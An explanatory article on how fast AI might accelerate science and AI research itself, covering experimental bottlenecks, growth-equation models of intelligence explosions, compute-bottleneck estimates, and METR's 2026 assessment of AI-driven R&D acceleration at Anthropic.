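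Calculating everything from the laws of physics would avoid the need for such data but is usually impractical. In the worst case, an exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore use approximations, and they need experiments to learn where these fail.

### What waiting does to a fast thinker

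Imagine a ten-year battery project made up of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would finish the thinking in about a month. The project would still take 2.08 years, which is 4.8 times faster than before. In general, if w is the share of the project spent waiting and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes,

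speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If w is 20 percent, thinking 1,000 times faster makes the whole project 4.98 times faster, and even unlimited thinking speed could not make it more than 5 times faster.

Suppose the system finds a way to avoid half of the waiting. The project then takes 1.08 years, which is 9.3 times faster than the original, and the limit on the speedup rises to 10. Removing that year of waiting saves far more time than any further increase in the speed of thought could. If the new method takes six months of laboratory work to develop, the first project takes 1.58 years and is 6.3 times faster than the original. Later projects can use the method without repeating that work.

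People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about speed, because they have different views of how much of the waiting is unavoidable. That amount also varies by field. Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting, while AI researchers mostly wait for computers and drug developers wait for patients.

### A drug trial that runs until 2030

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and about half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to find a protein to target and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval.

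Insilico Medicine's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says AI has helped the company get from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. After that, he says, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Proffitt also reports that the company plans for approval in September 2030, four years after the first patient.

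| Stage | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| Produce initial results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
| Wait for the regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 |

An AI that did all the analysis and paperwork instantly would save at most four of the trial's 48 months. Enrolment takes more than half of the time. The company expects to need about 50 sites, so each will enrol an average of one patient every four months. Doubling the number of sites might shorten enrolment by 13 months. Better organisation could shorten everything except the 52 weeks of treatment, so even if the rest were instant, this trial could go at most four times as fast.

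Insilico Medicine could have planned a shorter treatment period, but it would have learned less. Its earlier Phase 2a trial measured lung function over only 12 weeks, and the disease gets worse over years. *AI Meets IPF* mentions that several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials over the past decade, so a good early result isn't enough to show that a drug works. A blood test might one day predict after three months how a patient's lungs will be after a year, but doctors would first have to follow patients for a year to check that its predictions were right.

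A better drug would also shorten the trial. The number of patients needed to detect a drug's benefit falls roughly with the square of the size of the benefit. If a drug worked twice as well, about 80 patients might be enough instead of 320, and enrolling them at the same rate would take under seven months. Regulators might still want more patients to look for rare side effects. Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work or work ambiguously. The mRNA COVID vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months.

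### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They start from a formula that economists use for the rate of progress:

g = a × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, and a is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 means that doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The formula divides by A^2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

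For progress to become ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to rise 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the usual 4 percent, to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. They estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems has been growing about 25-fold a year. Even in their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, or about ten million-fold over a decade. By the formula, that would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

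They acknowledge that the formula counts only thinking. They accept that the need for physical labour, laboratory equipment and sequential experiments will slow progress, and they expect smaller gains in fields such as drug development and particle physics. They still think a century of progress in a decade is likely.

The safety margin between 620 and ten million doesn't protect against this problem, because even ten million times as much research effort wouldn't reveal the result of a 52-week trial in a week. If all research happened in a single sequence, a tenfold speed-up would be possible only if unavoidable waiting took up less than a tenth of the original time. But a thousand trials can run at the same time, so the limit depends on how many steps have to follow one another. Reaching the medicines of 2125 will take at least 20 years if they are five rounds of four-year trials away,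 but could take eight if they are two rounds away.

Amodei reaches a similar figure for biology by asking what smarter researchers could have done. He borrows the economic idea of the marginal return to a factor of production. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a field short of data may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei thinks biology would gain a lot. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck.

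Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists discovered CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both would mean at least 100 times the normal pace. Several years would leave time for failed experiments and new equipment, while in a single year almost everything would have to work the first time.

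The CRISPR example is good evidence that people miss discoveries they already have the data to make, but it is weaker evidence for a general tenfold speed-up because it comes from a list of successes. Many other ideas must have looked as promising as CRISPR and led nowhere, and biologists often needed experiments to find that out.

### Decades or weeks?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, partly because new technology spreads slowly through the economy. They also expect delays before a product is ready to spread. In slides summarising the argument, Narayanan lists speed limits at every stage, including the difficulty of making a capable system reliable. He says AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing", and gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

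Learning by doing can be slow even for a fast learner. For example, Americans have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive. A fleet of 1,000 self-driving cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take two years to cover that distance, and that would still be too few miles to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. A company could learn faster with a million cars, but it would have to put them on the road before knowing whether they were safe.

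This argument is strong wherever failures are dangerous, but it doesn't apply to AI's recent successes in mathematics, which required no learning by doing in the outside world. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from a slow start, since effects that are gradual at first may later stop following the pattern of earlier technologies.

Both sides tend to argue about physical technology in general. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. They propose choosing one technology, defining it concretely, specifying how many AI workers there are and what equipment they can use, and then estimating how long developing it would take.

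The physical world isn't always slow. In what may be the only public example, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. At one doubling every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year, although the robots would have to be built first.

Such estimates can be useful long before anyone can build the technology. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples. They also accept that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but argue that this matters less than it seems, because if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter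 ones surely could too.

For a battery that has to last 15 years, an estimate of this kind would depend heavily on whether researchers need 15 years to test it. Chemists often speed up ageing by heating a battery. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C increase, so a battery kept 40°C hotter than normal might age 15 years in 11 months. But heat can also cause failures that would never happen at room temperature and hide failures that would happen. To know which test results apply at room temperature, researchers would need either a much better theory of how batteries age or a set of batteries that had already been stored for 15 years.

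## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Researchers can find out whether a new way of training AI works without a long physical test, such as storing a battery for 15 years. AI research needs people to think of improvements and computers to test them on, and an AI that could do the thinking would also run on computers. Economists and forecasters have therefore tried to write recursive self-improvement as an equation, to see whether progress would speed up, hold steady or gradually stop.

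### The growth equation

Most of these models build on one line:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the AI's capability on some numerical scale, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent r describes how much a better AI speeds up its own improvement. Doubling A makes improvement 2^r times as fast, which is about 1.4 times when r is 0.5, twice when r is 1, and four times when r is 2.

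If r is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, A keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is above 1, the percentage rises along with A, and A becomes infinite on a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so A initially grows at 10 percent a year in every row.

| r | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
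|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.0 | Infinite since year 10 |

Hardly anyone expects intelligence to become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the asymptote as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before that date. The equation can still be useful until that factor dominates, just as exponential growth describes a population well until food runs short.

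Deciding what A should measure is harder. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Most modellers avoid the problem by defining A as efficiency, meaning how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing.

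### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for technological progress is a version of an equation the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, to allow for duplicated work (the stepping-on-toes effect), and β is above zero, to allow for ideas getting harder to find (the fishing-out effect). If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 29 percent.

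With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. Jones argued that technology has nonetheless kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has grown too. AI could provide researchers much faster. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing available and A is how much research the AI gets out of each unit of it. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

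dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which means the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.25 and progress accelerates. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for technology in general are λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which would give r = −0.65. An explosion therefore requires AI software to be much easier to keep improving than most technology.

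Many papers instead use the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases, and often call it r as well. "Returns to research" is a clearer name, because the ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

Ord notes that an equation in which A is efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. The number of copies of the AI keeps growing, but no copy gets smarter. He considers this something of a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making themselves smarter.

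### How long each round takes

Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, worked out a simple case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the engineering behind this. After the first doubling, the AI engineers run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

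Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first five doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years, so after four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on they double four times a year, a 16-fold increase each year. Their speed no longer becomes infinite, but after five years they are 512 times as fast as at the start, compared with less than 6 times if every doubling had taken two years.

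Ord's main result is that generation time determines whether growth has a vertical asymptote. In the growth equation, every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, someone has to train and test a new system before it can help, so progress comes in steps.

If each round of improvement takes a year and adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. This is faster than any exponential, yet A is finite on every date. In the matching growth equation, with r = 2 and k = 1, A reaches infinity after only one year. A can also grow without limit in one year if each round adds just 1, provided the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into the year, so A passes every number by the end of it.

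So A has an asymptote only if it rises without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. Generation times that keep shrinking can still add up to an infinite total, as they would if they were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on.

Training and testing a large model always takes some time, and Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. His analysis therefore usually gives growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, which the simple growth equation can't produce. Training time, which the AI Futures Project added to its model in 2026, is one obstacle to ever shorter generations. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Better training methods take months to put to use, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking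 technology could take decades.

Capability may also hit a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each limit AI to well below the level of a perfect reasoner, and a particular AI might stall even sooner because of its own flaws. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research and each round of improvement gets shorter, become a very fast exponential once the rounds can't shrink further, and then level off.

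A takeoff can be fast even without an asymptote. If AI made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the previous rate.

### What a few years of data can show

Ord also shows that we can't determine from returns observed over a finite period whether growth will explode, unless we make strong assumptions about the equation. Part of the problem is that measurements of AI are far too rough to distinguish between the values of A in the table above after two years (1.21, 1.22 and 1.25).

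Even with perfect measurements, we couldn't predict whether A reaches infinity, because that depends on what happens at every later level of A. For example, r might stay at 1.5 for three years and then fall as the AI runs out of easy improvements. Or r might stay at 0.8 for three years and then rise when the AI learns to do the one part of research that still needed people.

Rising growth rates don't settle the question either. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third and so on, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it could do so forever without reaching infinity. The choice of scale can also create an infinity that means little. An AI that stops making mistakes on some set of tasks has an infinite average time between mistakes, but its score is only 100 percent.

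Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against one. These measurements are probably more useful for short forecasts. Five years of returns at 1.2 are a reasonable guide to the next year or two. An AI could go from human level to far beyond it in that time, whether or not the curve has an asymptote.

### The software-only scenario

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 paper for Forethought that an intelligence explosion might not need any new chips. In their scenario, AI takes over all AI research and finds more efficient algorithms. The same chips can then do more AI research, which leads to even better algorithms. New chip factories take years to build, so if better software is enough, most of the takeoff could happen before the hardware changes much.

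The scenario requires returns to research above 1. To estimate the returns, researchers compare how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every 8 months and effort doubled every 12, the returns would be 12/8, or 1.5. Eth and Davidson put them between 1 and 4, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which compares the published estimates. They include one by Erdil and colleagues from computer chess and two in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Another comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

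Suppose the returns are 2 and researchers never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes only 71 percent as long. The last column of the table, calculated the same way, shows how long ten doublings would take under the published estimates if the first took six months and AI did all the research.

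| Estimate | Based on | Returns to research | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10.3 years |
| Tadepalli | Several estimates of AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4.1 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.20 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.9 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.7 years |

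Ten doublings would make AI about 1,000 times as efficient. For comparison, the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Ten doublings would take 6.4 years if the returns were 0.93, five years if they were exactly 1, and 4.1 years if they were 1.07. Progress eventually accelerates if returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below it, but returns slightly above or below 1 give similar times for a gain of this size. Over the next few years, the difference between returns of 1.2 and 1.9 matters more than which side of 1 they fall on.

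The data can't distinguish between these values. Most of the ranges include 1, Ho and Whitfill describe the available measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect, and Tadepalli's two growth rates cover different periods. Davidson and Houlden nevertheless guess that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60 percent) fit more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year. They give only about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

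Tadepalli objects that models of this type let quantity replace quality without limit. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

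Tadepalli's main estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, the latter based on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. That figure depends on ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The speed of efficiency improvements may be the most useful input to measure next, because knowing it would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs combined.

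AI does not yet do all AI research, but in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much improvements in AI already speed up further improvements. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, on which doubling a model's training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself without more people or computers, each doubling must make AI research about twice as productive, a gain of roughly 15 percent per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 percent per point, so each doubling would make research about 1.5 times as productive. That is below the threshold, but they think the gain per point has been rising.

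They also warn that an acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient would make training as a whole less than twice as efficient. AI could also get rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work.

### Would computing for experiments run out?

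AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers might have far more ideas than they could test.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains this objection with a standard formula from economics. If labour and computing matter equally at the start, it is

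speed = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of research labour and K is the amount of computing, both relative to their starting levels. When ρ is below zero, neither can fully replace the other. With computing fixed at 1 and unlimited labour, the speed of progress approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). This ceiling is 4 times the starting speed if ρ is −0.5, 32 times if ρ is −0.2, and 1,024 times if ρ is −0.1. Modest disagreements about ρ therefore lead to very different estimates of takeoff speed.

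One objection to the low ceilings involves a hypothetical AI company that has all the computers of a present-day one but only one, rather slow, researcher. Someone there could use the same formula to argue that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only 4 times as fast. That would be absurd, because today's companies already progress far more than 4 times as fast as one slow person could. The formula avoids this result only if it accounts for how short of labour the company is. With a thousandth of today's labour and ρ at −0.5, the ceiling is about 1,000 times the company's starting speed. A ceiling of 4 therefore also depends on assuming that today's companies are as short of computing as they are of good researchers.

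Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the question in their title, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, which measures how much more computing the companies used per employee as computing got cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough for an explosion to be possible. If it is below 1, computing is a bottleneck, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

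Two ways of measuring computing gave opposite answers about whether labour can replace it. Using the total amount of computing, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace computing. Using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The answers differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary.

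Neither number deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. They say the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much. In a later paper with Cunningham, they call their results inconclusive.

The two answers make the disagreement more precise. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run gives reliable results, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at using small models to predict how large ones will perform. A superhuman researcher might well be better at this, which would make experiments cheaper as AI improved. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and a company may have to pay for a large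 one to find out which.

### Adding chips and money

In Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, released as a draft in January 2023, the amount of computing can change. In its compute-centred model, AI gets better as companies spend more on training, chips improve and researchers find better algorithms. AI then speeds up the work on chips and algorithms, even before it can do all of that work. The report combines these inputs as "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms.

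Davidson's report defines takeoff as the move from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, which would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year and two years if it grew 100-fold a year. Assuming AI reaches human level by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than one year, 50 percent that it lasts less than three, and 80 percent that it lasts less than ten.

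A long takeoff is possible in Davidson's model because AI may be good at the first 20 percent of tasks for reasons that don't help with the rest. Machines now do most of the work people did in 1700, which was largely farming, but they are far from doing everything. A short takeoff becomes more likely if human-level AI is easier to build than Davidson assumed. Cutting the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000 raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 25 to 40 percent.

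Davidson's best guess was that AI would then go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. The main reason is that so much AI labour would suddenly be available. Suppose 20,000 human researchers can double the efficiency of AI software in two years, which is 40,000 years of work. If ideas are 100 times harder to find by the time AI reaches human level, the next doubling takes 4 million years of work. But a company that can afford to train such an AI might be able to run 100 million copies of it, which could do that work in about two weeks.

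The two-week figure assumes that 100 million researchers never duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the doubling takes about four months. A shortage of computing power for experiments would lengthen it further, so whether the estimate of under a year holds depends on how the dispute over bottlenecks is resolved.

### From chimpanzees to humans

In all these models, capability rises along a smooth curve. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even if the underlying quantities rise smoothly, what an AI can do with them may change abruptly. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. After a thousand generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 if each leads to 0.99 new ones on average, but grow to 21 billion if each leads to 1.01. The physics is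 the same, and a little extra uranium is enough to turn the first case into the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that intelligence has thresholds. The two brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module. The largest visible difference is that human brains are three or four times the size. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model only a few times larger than today's might make a similar leap, though they accept that the leap might instead require a new design and a decade of research.

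The comparison is weakest when it concerns size. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate that language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That is equivalent to five or six successive increases, each proportionally as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. The models became far more useful, but none of those increases produced a gap as sharp as the one between chimpanzees and humans. Extra size evidently doesn't always provide whatever made the difference in our ancestors.

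Much of the human advantage also comes from culture. People had modern-sized brains for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone built a rocket, and in that time they developed language, writing and science, and passed on what they learned. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI started with some of that culture because it learned from human writing, so it can't make the same leap again.

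Evolution never selected chimpanzees for engineering, so we don't know how much engineering a chimpanzee-sized brain could do. AI developers, by contrast, train their models for every valuable skill they can, which makes it less likely that a major ability will appear suddenly at some threshold.

The argument is stronger when applied to a missing ability. AI still lacks continual learning, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that fixing its long-term memory might suddenly make its other abilities far more useful. Even a clever person would make a poor scientist if they forgot each day's work overnight. If thousands of copies of a model could learn from their work and share the results, they might accumulate knowledge much as human cultures do, but far faster.

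From outside, mathematics in 2026 looks like a threshold of this kind. AI went from contest puzzles to some of the field's most famous open problems in little more than a year, although its developers improved it steadily throughout. But the same models did not become equally good at everything else, whereas the human advantage over chimpanzees extends to almost every kind of thinking. The human brain took millions of years to reach its present size, which is fast for evolution, but that doesn't tell us how long an AI company would need.

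## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, study how fast its research was moving. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing the data.

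### The estimate for Anthropic

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests.

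The main public evidence of acceleration is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

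The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not METR's decisions about which models to include and how task difficulty is distributed. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

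The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help.

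So far, AI has mostly sped up human researchers' work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

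Outside readers can examine and dispute the benchmark trend, but they can't do this with the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The redaction makes takeoff speed harder to forecast, since a doubling caused by AI might lead to further acceleration, while one caused by hiring would not. Publishing everything might still not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

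In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate for 1.97 but would have been equally accurate for 1.2, so readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

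METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose where a redaction mattered. But it depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. Anthropic had also offered one member of METR's team a job during talks with the company. The member turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work because of the offer.

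### Twice the pace takes more than twice the productivity

If AI made every researcher at a company twice as productive, the company's progress would not double, because progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more productive researchers must be for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

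Progress comes from training compute and from better software. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so software has to provide all of the extra progress. For the overall pace of progress to double, software must now improve 3 times as fast if it used to provide half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two-thirds.

Finding better software in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that

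software progress = √(labour × experiment computing)

If the computing power available for experiments grows no faster than before, improving software 3 times as fast takes 9 times the labour. The table shows the same calculation for other values in METR's range.

| Overall pace | Labour needed if software provided two-thirds of progress | Labour needed if software provided half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
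| 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 16 times | 25 times |

Doubling staff productivity would speed up overall progress by only 21 to 28 percent. An overall pace of 1.3 to 3 times normal would not surprise METR, but in the table this corresponds to a much wider range of productivity gains, from about 2 to 25 times.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so AI has to contribute more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the gain must be about tenfold, though it could be much more or less.

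A tenfold gain in this sense is much more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such a gain by what a company would accept in exchange for its AI. A fourfold gain means the company would be just as happy without AI if its employees could each do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

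### How far to trust researchers' own estimates

Cotra points out that tenfold is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it has good reason to distrust such answers.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers, randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. According to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), the programmers took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI. They believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

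We can infer little from that slowdown about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The more lasting lesson is that even expert programmers can misjudge how AI affects their own work, since these programmers believed it had sped them up when measurements showed it had slowed them down.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the trial no longer gave a good measure of how much AI helped. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make it look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once.

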